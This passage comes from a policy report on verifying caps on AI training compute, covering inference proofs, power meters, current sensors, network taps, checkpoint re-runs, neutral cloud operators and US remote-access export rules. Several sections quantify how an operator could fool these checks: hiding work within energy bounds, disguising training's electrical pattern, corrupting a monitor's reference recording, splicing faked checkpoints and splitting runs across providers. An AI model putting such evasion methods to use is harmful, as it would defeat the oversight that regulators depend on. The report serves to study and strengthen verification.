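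A regulator could reduce the computation needed by asking for proofs of only a random sample of replies. FlashProve can prove replies after the model has produced them, so the company could commit to a record of all its replies before the regulator chooses which to test. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to 10% to the GPU time. A company that falsified 1% of its record would have about a 99% chance of getting caught in a random sample of 460 replies.

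### Why valid proofs leave room for other work

A proof that a model produced a reply doesn't show how long the work took or what the other accelerators were doing at the time. The verifier therefore also needs to know the total computing available to the company and the least computing that could have produced the declared replies. The difference between the two is the most that the company could have used for something else.

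A company could complete a secret run even if it gave a valid proof for every reply it sent to customers. The accelerators at the invented site provide 876 million hours a year, and a secret run of 10^26 operations needs 69 million. Suppose the company declares that it used 850 million hours to answer customers, and suppose proving the replies takes no computing time. If the replies really took that long, only 26 million hours remain, too few for the run. But if the company has secretly found a way to produce the same replies in 10% less time, it has another 85 million hours, which is enough.

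Cryptographic proofs create a similar problem because they take so much computing to produce that a company with a faster prover could declare the hours a slower one would need and use the difference for training. The verifier would have to keep up with the best methods for both inference and proofs, including any the company had kept secret. Undeclared accelerators would add more hours that no proof accounts for.

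Anthropic claims only that proofs of inference could contribute to a set of tools for checking rules on the pace of AI development. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, likewise says that technical checks on inference would work alongside measures to account for undeclared computation. Lui also warns against relying too heavily on checks meant to show that monitored machines run only permitted models. Such checks could support a pause in training, but a rule that allows training up to a cap also needs a way to verify the training itself, which is arguably harder. Researchers at the AViD workshop discussed proofs of how much computation a training run used, which could show that a declared model stayed within the cap. Like proofs of inference, though, they would have difficulty accounting for a model that the company never declared.

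Proofs could be more effective as a condition of service. If the law allowed companies to offer only approved models, customers' software could reject any reply without proof that an approved model produced it. A company would then need the proof to do business, much as a website needs a certificate that browsers accept. This would make it harder to sell access to a secretly trained model, but it would not stop the company from training one and using it internally.

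## Measurements taken outside the operator's software

An operator can use software to falsify a report, but accelerators must draw electricity to compute, and thousands of them must exchange data to train one model. A regulator could measure both with its own instruments, such as a power meter on the supply cable, a sensor clamped around a chip's power wires, or a network tap, which copies the traffic between machines. The readings would reach the regulator without passing through any software the operator controls, so the argument's third premise, that the verifier sees only the operator's reports, would be false. But the regulator would still have to trust the instruments and know how to infer the computation from their readings.

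### The precedent of nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have worked this way for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, places cameras and tamper-evident seals in plants that others own and run.

Baker and colleagues describe several nuclear practices that could also work in data centers. IAEA inspectors read the instruments' logs at the plant, under the owner's supervision, so the instruments need not transmit anything. Inspectors also visit plants during construction to confirm there are no hidden rooms or pipes. The owner's staff accompany them throughout, and the owner can examine a random sample of the instruments for functions that nobody agreed to. An AI company would want that right too, because a device inside its data center might be used to steal its models.

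At the invented site, seals on the servers would show whether the company had opened a server to bypass a sensor or remove accelerators. Cameras could cover the racks and the loading dock, and a visit during construction could rule out a hidden room with space for 3,125 servers. Inspectors would also need to look for power cables and backup generators that bypass the meter. The regulator would have to trust its inspectors and believe that the company can't repair a broken seal or feed a camera false pictures in the months between visits. If the company refused to let the inspectors in, the regulator could treat that as a violation, as nuclear inspectors can.

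These measures don't show what the chips are computing, and they don't reveal undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own work.

### How the methods combine

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's problem into four questions:

1. Did the declared work run as declared?
2. Does the declared work follow the rules?
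3. Did the declared machines do any other large-scale work?
4. Does the organization have machines that it hasn't declared?

Baker and colleagues use "layer" to mean a set of similar methods that answers all four questions. In the layer built around physical sensors, the verifier re-runs samples of the declared work on chips it trusts, tests the declared models on those chips, uses power meters and other sensors to look for extra work, and tracks accelerators from the factory to the scrapyard. Another layer uses network taps for the first and third questions. Baker and colleagues also propose four other sources of assurance, from security features in the chips to whistleblowers, each of which would form its own layer.

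A company will cheat on whichever question the verifier is least able to answer, so excellent power meters are of little use to a regulator who can't count the company's chips. If several layers of verification each cover every question, the company has to defeat all of them on the question it chooses, and trying to defeat one layer may expose it to another. For example, a state could hide a data center from satellites by building it underwater, but few companies have built one, and their employees might reveal the project.

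No one can install a complete technical layer today. Baker and colleagues expect that it will remain possible to circumvent the methods based on chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on many problems. The most detailed measurements so far concern the third question, and their results depend heavily on what the verifier tries to infer from the electricity supply.

### How much work a power meter can miss

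Every operation uses energy, so the energy a chip consumes should limit how much hidden work it can do. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that limit for a single chip over a fixed period, assuming only that the meter can be trusted and that the declared work ran.

Total energy use doesn't show exactly how much computing a chip did, because the energy per operation varies. Transistors use energy when they switch, so multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying numbers whose digits keep changing. On an Nvidia A100, the same kind of 16-bit arithmetic used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. An honest company might have had numbers that take the most energy, so the verifier can't object until the total exceeds what the declared work would use with those numbers. A cheating company can do its declared work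 with numbers that take less energy and use the difference for hidden work.

The company can save more energy on overhead, the power a chip draws for everything except arithmetic. Overhead varied by 41.2 watts, depending partly on whether the chip was cold or had just finished heavy work. The company can also do its hidden work in 8-bit integers, which use as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation and run up to twice as fast as the 16-bit format.

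Let h be the declared utilization, meaning the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work takes up. The hidden work, measured as a multiple of the same capacity, has to fit within two limits:

- energy: sh + b, where s is the spread in the cost of a declared operation divided by the cost of a hidden one, and b is the spread in overhead power divided by the power that hidden operations would draw at the 16-bit peak rate
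- time: (1 − h)g, where g is the speed of the hidden number format divided by that of the declared one

The most the company can hide is the smaller of the two, or min[sh + b, (1 − h)g]. Declaring more work gives the company more energy to divert but less time to use it, so the worst case for the verifier comes where the limits are equal. The A100's published peaks are 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format and 624 trillion in 8-bit integers:

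- s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14
- b = 41.2 watts ÷ (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion a second) ≈ 41.2 ÷ 159 ≈ 0.26
- g = 624 ÷ 312 = 2
- 2.14h + 0.26 = 2(1 − h), so h ≈ 0.42
- the hidden work is then 2 × (1 − 0.42) ≈ 1.16

A company that declared 42% utilization might therefore hide, on top of its declared work, 1.16 times as many operations as the chip could do at full 16-bit speed. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden operations use the faster format.

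This upper bound probably overstates what a company could do. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as few resources as possible, and that the chip reaches its published peak speeds. With the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the bound falls to 0.91. If the hidden work has to use a 16-bit format, which they consider highly likely for training a frontier model, the bound at the published peak speeds is 0.66.

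They also built schedules to test how much work a cheating operator could hide in practice. In each pair of ten-second runs, the honest run did the declared work with numbers that take more energy to process, then idled. The cheating run did the same work with numbers that take less, and filled the spare time with 8-bit arithmetic. In one pair, the honest run used 1,291 joules on average and the cheating run 1,279, so the energy readings gave no reason for suspicion. The largest hidden load that passed was 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true maximum for this chip and this kind of check is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

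At its peak speed, the invented site could do about 8.6 × 10^24 operations a day. A company that hid 1.16 times that capacity would complete 10^26 hidden operations in about 10 days, and at 0.41 times it would need about 28 days. These figures extrapolate from measurements of single chips of one type to 100,000 faster chips. Kimpson and colleagues give no formula for many chips behind one meter. They also used the chip's own counter as a laboratory instrument to read the energy. A meter on the supply cable would include cooling and power conversion, which would add uncertainty.

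A company also could not train a model in those 10 days, because the figure assumes 8-bit operations, the least demanding kind, running at peak speed. At the site's sustained training speed, 10^26 operations would take 29 days with every accelerator available, or about 50 days if declared work occupied 42% of the time.

### What would make the bound tighter

The verifier can lower the bound by learning more about the declared work or by assuming more about the hidden work. Each row in this table adds a condition to the rows above it:

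| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most that the company can hide, as a multiple of capacity | Days to hide 10^26 operations at the invented site |
|---|---|---|
| The energy used and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 10 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two measured language-model blocks | 0.071 | 163 |
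| The chip was in use throughout, so it was never cold | 0.059 | 196 |

The verifier can re-run the declared work on its own A100s to measure how much energy it should have used. Kimpson and colleagues assume that this leaves an uncertainty of about 0.05 picojoules per operation, based on differences of 2% to 3% between chips of the same model. But the energy used also depends on the chip's voltage, which changes with its clock speed, and a power meter doesn't reveal either. Without the clock speed, the bound stays close to 1. An antenna beside the rack might provide the clock speed independently of the operator, but no method of doing this is ready for use.

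The last two conditions assume limits on what the cheater can do. To justify the third row, the researchers ran part of a real language model in 8-bit form and found that each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times the minimum they had measured with zeros. They don't claim that all useful work uses this much energy, so a company with a more efficient method could exceed the bound. If the verifier could also measure the overhead directly, the bound would fall to 0.030, and hiding 10^26 operations would take more than a year. For now, a regulator with only a power meter can't rule out a hidden run of that size at the invented site.

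### Re-running the declared work

All of these bounds assume that the declared work ran. If the company declared a job it never ran, it could use all of that job's time and energy for something else.

The verifier can test a declaration by repeating parts of the work on a trusted cluster, a small group of machines that it supplies and guards. A company training a model periodically saves copies of the model's state, called checkpoints. The verifier picks a checkpoint at random, trains from there with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. For a finished model, it can rerun a random sample of requests and compare the replies. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company control the outer room around the cluster and everything that leaves it, so that the verifier learns the result of the test but can't take the model.

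This works better when checkpoints are closer together. A 29-day run at the invented site with hourly checkpoints has 696 segments. Repeating seven of them, or about 1% of the run, would occupy 1,000 accelerators for about 29 days. If the company had faked 5% of the segments, seven perfect checks would have about a 30% chance of catching it. With a checkpoint every six minutes, the same amount of computing would cover 70 segments and raise the chance to about 97%.

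But a company might fake a record that passes. It could join parts of two runs. Only the segment at the join would be false, so a random sample would probably miss it. To catch this, the verifier would need a quick test of every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights. The company could also write code that copies finished weights out of the supposed training data instead of calculating them. Baker and colleagues list defenses, including random starting weights, a random order for the data, and tests of whether the model remembers what it has just seen. They say it is unclear which combination would rule out every fake.

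Even when the operator is honest, repeating a calculation doesn't always give exactly the same result, because some calculations vary slightly between runs. The verifier has to accept these differences without also accepting faked results, although the variation looked small in some training experiments. The verifier also has to trust the chips in its own cluster. That may be difficult if it has to use the same type of chip as the operator and a company in the operator's country designed it, since the chips could contain a hidden flaw.

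### Recognizing training by its electrical pattern

The energy measurements give one total for a whole period. A sensor that follows the electricity supply from moment to moment records much more detail. Training has a distinctive rhythm because the chips repeatedly calculate intensively, exchange results and update the model.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power wires of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. To disguise a job from an external sensor, an operator would have to change the job itself, and the four disguises they tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. The most effective one mixed small training updates into a stream of inference.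 Without training on examples of it, the classifier recognized this disguise only 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power at each update raised this to at least 98%.

A verifier can't collect examples of every possible disguise. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore tested an approach that Scher and Thiergart had described, in which the verifier records the permitted work and treats anything that looks different as suspicious. Kimpson recorded the supply current of one H200 GPU for 23.4 hours. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. Kimpson disguised training in five ways: alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference, varying the timing of its steps, padding those steps, and lowering the chip's power limit.

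The model learned only from recordings of declared work, and it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including those with training under each of the five disguises. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor on a day with 188 usable episodes of training hidden among inference, some only five seconds long. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

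Most of those 8.8 hours were idle time, so the false-alarm rate is very uncertain. If each of the invented site's 100,000 accelerators had a monitor this accurate, the regulator would still get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. It would have to look for simultaneous alarms from thousands of chips, which a large run should produce. An alarm shows only that the work differed from the declaration. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate before concluding that anyone has broken a rule.

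### Corrupting the reference recording

The method's main weakness is its reference recording of permitted work, because the verifier makes it on the operator's chips while the operator controls what those chips run. Kimpson divided the recording into two parts. One part trains the model on declared work, and the other sets the alarm threshold at a level that 95% of its windows do not exceed.

If the company secretly trains for a short time while the verifier records the second part, the threshold rises because some of the supposedly permitted windows now look very unusual. Adding 18 windows of training (about 90 seconds) to the original 340 (about 28 minutes) was enough to reduce detection of the hardest disguise to zero. The monitor gave no sign of the problem, since it raised fewer alarms on declared work than before.

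An honest mistake can be just as damaging. When Kimpson left idling and prompt-reading out of the first part of the reference but included idling in the second, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms on the test day's declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of both parts, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, so a verifier would at least have noticed a problem.

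The verifier can test for a silent failure by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. After the honest mistake, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of this training, which would have exposed the fault. But after the 18 corrupted windows, it still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training while missing disguised training, so the test has to resemble what a cheater would do. The verifier also needs to watch the operator record the reference, and to repeat the recording on several days. In a rough check, a monitor using references from a single day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

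The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. The operator did not adapt the disguises to the monitor, and Kimpson did not test the disguise that had given Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble. The near-perfect detection rate is a strong result for these conditions, but a state that could practice against a copy of the monitor might evade detection more often.

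### One meter for the whole site

A sensor on every chip would mean 100,000 devices at the invented site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether training could be detected with a single meter on a whole facility's electricity supply. At that level the training cycle repeats about once a second, but its pace drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down. They used a sonar method for tracking a drifting tone through noise.

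In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated it, hiding up to 73% of the five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. If that held at the invented site, a 29-day run would take between 56 and 106 days.

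No one has yet tried this on a real facility. The main simulations assume that nothing between the chips and the meter, such as battery storage, smooths out the cycle, so a verifier would have to inspect the power system as well as guard the meter. The method detects training only by its regular rhythm, so it would also flag other work with a similar rhythm.

### Amount and kind

The meter and the sensor performed differently partly because they were used for different tasks. The meter was used to bound the amount of work from total energy, and it could miss more than a whole chip's worth of hidden work. The sensor, Kimpson's probe, was used to recognize the kind of work from its pattern, and it caught almost all hidden training. Two jobs can use the same energy and still have very different patterns, so the probe, which took about 200,000 readings a second, or a million in each window, might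 well have flagged the cheating runs that matched an honest run's energy, though neither study tried this. The probe could not have measured total energy, because it registered only changes in the current.

The kind of evidence a regulator needs depends on the rule. If a site may only run finished models, any measured pattern that suggests training is enough reason to investigate. The hypothetical rule allows training up to 10^26 operations, so the reference includes training as a declared workload. A second model trained the same way could look just like the first. Extra inference might also go unnoticed if it resembled the declared inference.

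In both cases the regulator has to know how much work the chips did, which the pattern alone doesn't show. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might compress its declared work into fewer chip-hours while preserving the expected pattern. A regulator could combine the two kinds of measurement with re-running, so that the company would have to match the energy, the pattern and the results at once. No one has yet measured how much a company could hide from this combination.

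### Taps on the network

Network traffic can help show which chips are working together on one large run. Baker and colleagues describe a trade-off between two places to tap it. The links between chips inside a server carry the most detailed information, but they run at terabytes a second through proprietary hardware that manufacturers would have to redesign. The connections between servers reveal less but are easier to tap, and they carry about 100 gigabytes a second.

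Even the slower connections produce far too much data to keep. A tap on one of them would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, and taps on all 12,500 servers at the hypothetical site could collect more than a million gigabytes a second, so the taps would have to save random samples. The verifier would then need to work out whether the samples came only from the declared program, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. The verifier could repeat some of the recorded calculations on trusted chips to check that they do what they appear to do.

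The verifier has to trust the taps and know that no important traffic bypasses them, which again requires inspectors to look for extra cables. If the company encrypts the traffic, it has to make the keys available on machines that both sides control. The company may also worry that the tap could be used to steal its models, so Baker and colleagues recommend a simple published design that both sides can examine.

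*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the company keep the sensitive data and the verifier hold only fingerprints of the evidence. The verifier can later choose a random part of the evidence, which the company must enter into a secure environment that produces a report in an agreed format. Both sides would need to trust only some analog components that they can inspect. The rest of the system's security comes from repeating calculations, comparing the results and physically monitoring the equipment.

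Regulators might be able to use taps sooner to enforce a complete halt in training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests re-running enough of a model's output to leave almost no room for hidden messages in the traffic, and wiping the machines' memory every few minutes so that new checkpoints disappear before the company can copy them elsewhere. Its rough guess is that these measures would take about a year to put in place and that developers would need at least another year to find ways around them. Memory wipes would not suit the invented rule, because a company that is allowed to train up to the cap needs to keep its checkpoints.

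## When a neutral third party runs the data center

Power meters, network taps and re-run calculations are meant to compensate for the regulated company having root access to its own machines. A government could change this by requiring companies to do large training runs on machines that another organization administers. The company would then be a tenant that could submit jobs but not alter the scheduler, the hypervisor or the logs.

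### The same quota with a different operator

In the three-premise argument, a cheating operator can send the same report as an honest one because the operator can change all the software, that software alone enforces the cap and reports on it, and the verifier sees only those reports. Suppose a separate provider now runs the invented site and rents its 100,000 accelerators to the company that wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the provider gains nothing if the company breaks the cap.

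The first premise is still true of the provider, which can change any software on the site, but it is false of the company. The argument requires that the party that wants to cheat can change the software, so it fails when that party is the company. The other two premises still hold. The regulator relies on the provider's scheduler and reads only the provider's reports, though the company no longer writes those reports.

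On day 29, the scheduler stops the run after counting about 69 million accelerator-hours against the company's training quota. The company can't set the usage factor to zero, add an exception to the admission code or start a program outside Slurm, because the provider hasn't given it the necessary rights. Any further training would add hours to the provider's report, so a regulator could use the report to tell a cheating tenant from an honest one.

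The company may also want to serve customers on some of the accelerators, and those hours shouldn't count toward the training quota. The provider would have to prevent large training runs on the machines set aside for customers. It could divide them into groups of 1,000, connect the groups only by slow links, and control the switches itself. Each group would take years to reach the cap.

This guarantee depends on trusting the provider's staff, software and buildings. The company could still look for a flaw in the hypervisor, bribe an administrator or rent more accelerators under another name. Cloud companies have long defended themselves against malicious tenants and dishonest employees, but a false name does them no harm as long as the customer pays. A provider that hands over whole machines without a hypervisor gives up some control, although Heim and colleagues point out that it still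 runs the network.

### What a cloud provider knows about its tenants

Heim and colleagues compare cloud companies with banks, which have to check who their customers are, keep records, and report or block suspicious payments. Few companies can supply enough computing to train a leading model, and each typically serves several AI developers. A regulator could therefore work through a handful of firms that already hold much of the information it needs. In 2024, after interviewing six providers and reading the privacy policies of several, the researchers described that information roughly as follows:

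| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the tenant falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but probably at a cost in performance |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | At some providers | Yes, but probably at a cost in performance |
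| Code, training data and settings | No, by design | The provider can't normally inspect them |

A provider knows quite precisely how much computing a tenant uses, but may be less sure who the tenant is. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers vet large customers the way banks vet risky clients, for example by commissioning a report on who ultimately owns the company.

Providers are also less sure what a tenant is doing. The classifiers mentioned earlier reached 95% accuracy mostly on test jobs the researchers ran themselves, on a few types of hardware. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer. A cap on total computing avoids some of this difficulty, because the hours a tenant rents limit the size of any job it could have run.

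A provider can't normally find out what data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a required safety test. Confidential computing might one day let a tenant prove these facts without revealing its code, but nobody had fully tested this in commercial use when the paper appeared.

Heim and colleagues propose that providers protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, check that a customer's work matches its declarations, and refuse or withdraw service when a customer breaks the rules. In the invented case, the provider would stop supplying training hours until the company produced a permit. Closing an account is technically easy, but blocking a particular model is much harder because the provider would have to see the customer's code or data to recognize it.

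A tenant could also split a run among several providers and stay below the cap at each. Heim and colleagues answer that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to conceal the next generation. That is a good answer for a run of 10^27 operations, but the company in the example wants only 2 × 10^26. It would need only three providers, each of which would see about two-thirds of the cap.

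Providers would notice the split only if they pooled their records, which could raise antitrust problems because they compete. Each could also report how fast a tenant can compute. A company that rents 25,000 accelerators for 40 days stays well below the cap, but at that speed it would reach the cap in 116 days, which might justify asking where it went next.

### What governments did with the idea

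The US government had already begun to give cloud companies a role when Heim and colleagues wrote. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for reports on foreign customers who trained very large models, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) explains that the rule would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and determine whether they were using US data centers to train AI models. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

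The Biden administration tried a broader approach in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three tiers for exports of advanced chips. The rule also aimed to restrict China's access to computing in offshore data centers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, the government took a narrower approach and published new conditions in the Federal Register for licenses to export certain chips to China. One condition is that the final recipient rigorously screen its customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

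Congress has been considering a more general law, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. According to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), BIS, the export control agency, did not treat cloud computing as an export at the time, and the bill would let it regulate and license remote access to controlled chips. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

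All of these measures concern foreign access to US computing, though Heim and colleagues also wanted providers to check domestic developers. None of the measures would make a cloud company enforce a training cap on an American tenant.

### Five tests of neutrality

A provider can enforce a limit on its tenant only if it wants to, or at least has no reason not to. A neutral operator is one that the limit does not bind and that gains nothing from a breach. A regulator could look for five conditions:

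- The provider owns no stake in the tenant.
- Its revenue does not depend on the breach.
- It trains no rival models.
- It has a legal duty to the verifier, with penalties for false reports.
- The tenant's government can't put pressure on it.

Most commercial providers have some trouble passing the revenue test, because a tenant that breaks a computing cap rents more computing. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, another 10^26 operations at the invented site would bring in about $139 million. The provider could earn the same money honestly if other customers were waiting for the accelerators, but almost all of it would be a gain from the breach if the accelerators would otherwise stand idle. A provider that is neutral during a chip shortage could therefore stop being neutral when there is a surplus.

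The legal duty can offset this. If the regulator had a 10% chance of discovering a false report, a fine above roughly $1.4 billion would cancel the expected gain. The regulator would still need some evidence other than the provider's reports, or the chance of discovery would be close to zero.

#### A provider that has invested in its tenant

Heim and colleagues cite OpenAI's ties with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon, and say that such partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024. These holdings change with every funding round, so a regulator would have to retest a cloud provider's neutrality regularly.

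A provider that owns shares in its tenant can gain much more from those shares than from extra rent if the cap is broken. If breaking the cap added $5 billion to the tenant's value, a provider with 27% of the shares would gain $1.35 billion, about ten times the extra rent in the example. The provider also fails the revenue test if the tenant has promised to buy ever more computing from it.

#### A provider that trains its own models

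Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing and also train models. When such a company trains its own models, it is an operator limiting itself, so the earlier points about operator-run software apply. When its tenant is a rival, it has a motive to hold the tenant strictly to the cap while exceeding the cap itself, or to report a violation that never happened.

The tenant also has reason to worry about its secrets and may insist on confidential computing, which would hide its code and data from the provider. The provider could still count accelerators and hours, so a cap on total computing would be easier to enforce than a rule about what the tenant trains.

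#### A state-owned data center

A government-owned data center may hold no shares in its tenant and train no models, but it still fails the test of government pressure if the tenant comes from the same country. If a treaty limits the state itself, the data center is not a third party, regardless of whose name is on the contract.

Governments can still put pressure on a privately owned operator. Heim and colleagues note that a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work when told to, and that the US government used surveillance powers in 2022 to gain access to more than 40,000 Microsoft accounts. A company's promise to stay neutral also may not last. In 2017 Microsoft proposed that technology companies act as a "Digital Switzerland" and refuse to take sides in cyberattacks, but five years later it was helping to defend the Ukrainian government's networks against Russia.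 Many people would approve of that choice, but a state that had relied on the earlier promise in a treaty would have been mistaken.

#### A small provider with one large customer

A small cloud provider may have no ownership stake in its tenant and still be unable to risk a dispute with it. If the tenant accounts for most of the provider's income, enforcing the cap could bankrupt the provider. Large providers can also depend heavily on one customer. CoreWeave told investors before its 2025 share listing that Microsoft had supplied 62% of its revenue the previous year.

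#### Making a provider more neutral

None of these four providers would pass every test. A better candidate would have many customers, train no models, own no shares in AI developers, and operate under a license from the verifier in a country that the tenant's government can't easily influence. Heim and colleagues recommend more outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection where developer and provider have close ties. In the longer term, they suggest that regulators could make a provider's license, or its access to new chips, depend on its independence from its customers. Antitrust law might also prevent the closest partnerships. Heim and colleagues compare a firm that is both developer and provider to a corporation that runs its own bank, and suggest that regulators may have to inspect such a firm directly.

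### The US rule on remote access

Since November 19, 2026, US export controls have relied on data centers to know who their customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it issued its rule on remote access to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the chips in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026; the title uses the Trump administration's term for AI).

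The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) limits computing for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to give such companies a significant amount of computing. If a data center takes on these customers later, its owner or operator may need the license. Data centers that already served them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

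BIS advised in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing cloud computing, and repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position indirectly, by controlling the chips according to how a data center will use them. The Remote Access Security Act would instead give BIS explicit authority over the remote access itself.

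#### How much computing the threshold allows

The license requirement applies above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If the accelerators at the invented site reach their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, then:

- 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP for each accelerator
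- 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 accelerators

At the site's sustained training speed, 750 accelerators would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The threshold is therefore far lower than the invented cap, and it limits how fast customers can compute rather than their total computation. A data center can check it by looking at which machines it has assigned to each customer, without classifying anyone's work.

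According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators must add up the computing at "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data as one system. A customer might still rent 700 accelerators from each of 12 unconnected operators. Together, the accelerators could complete 10^26 operations in a little under a year, if the customer could train efficiently over the slow connections between sites. Each operator would see a customer below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how the rule adds up computing across sites.

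#### Reliance on what data centers know

The rule depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. A company can't avoid responsibility by refusing to look, and the rule requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. But the table above suggests that identity is among the easiest things for a tenant to falsify. A Chinese company could rent through a firm in another country whose owners are hidden, and an honest data center might report accurately on that firm without knowing about the Chinese company behind it.

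A dishonest operator is a bigger problem. It has root access, keeps the customer list and earns money from the forbidden customers, so it fails the revenue test. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service might confirm that the chips are where they should be, but it wouldn't show who had rented them. The US government has strong leverage, since an operator that loses access to new American chips may soon lose its business. The threat of losing that access deters an operator only if BIS can discover the violation from a source such as an informant or an intelligence agency.

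A second part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them. Shipments to companies with US headquarters are exempt if reports are filed. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. They regularly inform the government, but they come from companies with a commercial interest in the trade.

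### Splitting the administration

A government might be unwilling or unable to move every large training run to a neutral provider. It could instead leave the machines in the company's building and give a neutral party some of the administrative powers.

In the strongest version, only the neutral party has root access to the physical machines, and the company works inside virtual machines. This gives the verifier almost the same software control as an outside provider, but the company's staff still have physical access. They could move accelerators into ordinary servers, so the neutral party would need its own seals, cameras or guards.

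The third party would also need staff on site day and night. Meta's engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. At the same rate per chip, the hypothetical site would have about 47 interruptions a day, and many repairs would need someone with root access. The company would regain root access if it kept an emergency account to avoid waiting for the third party's staff.

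In a lighter version, the neutral party controls only the network switches. The company keeps root access to its 12,500 servers, so it can change the scheduler, the code and the logs. But if the switches divide the site into 100 groups of 1,000 accelerators, the company can't combine the groups into one fast training run unless it installs new cables. The neutral party would have far fewer devices to administer, and the company could repair its own servers. This version still fails if the company can train over slow links or has another site.

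In either arrangement, the neutral party holds powers that the company lacks, unlike an outside approver whom a company with root can bypass.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Another proposal would place outside experts inside the company without giving them control of the machines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued for embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report can be incomplete. A data center's logs can also be long and still leave things out.

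*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law that would place evaluators inside laboratories, require risk assessments, and let the government block dangerous training. Evaluators do not need root access to a company's machines to examine its work. The company would still administer the accounts and dashboards they used, and could filter what appeared there.

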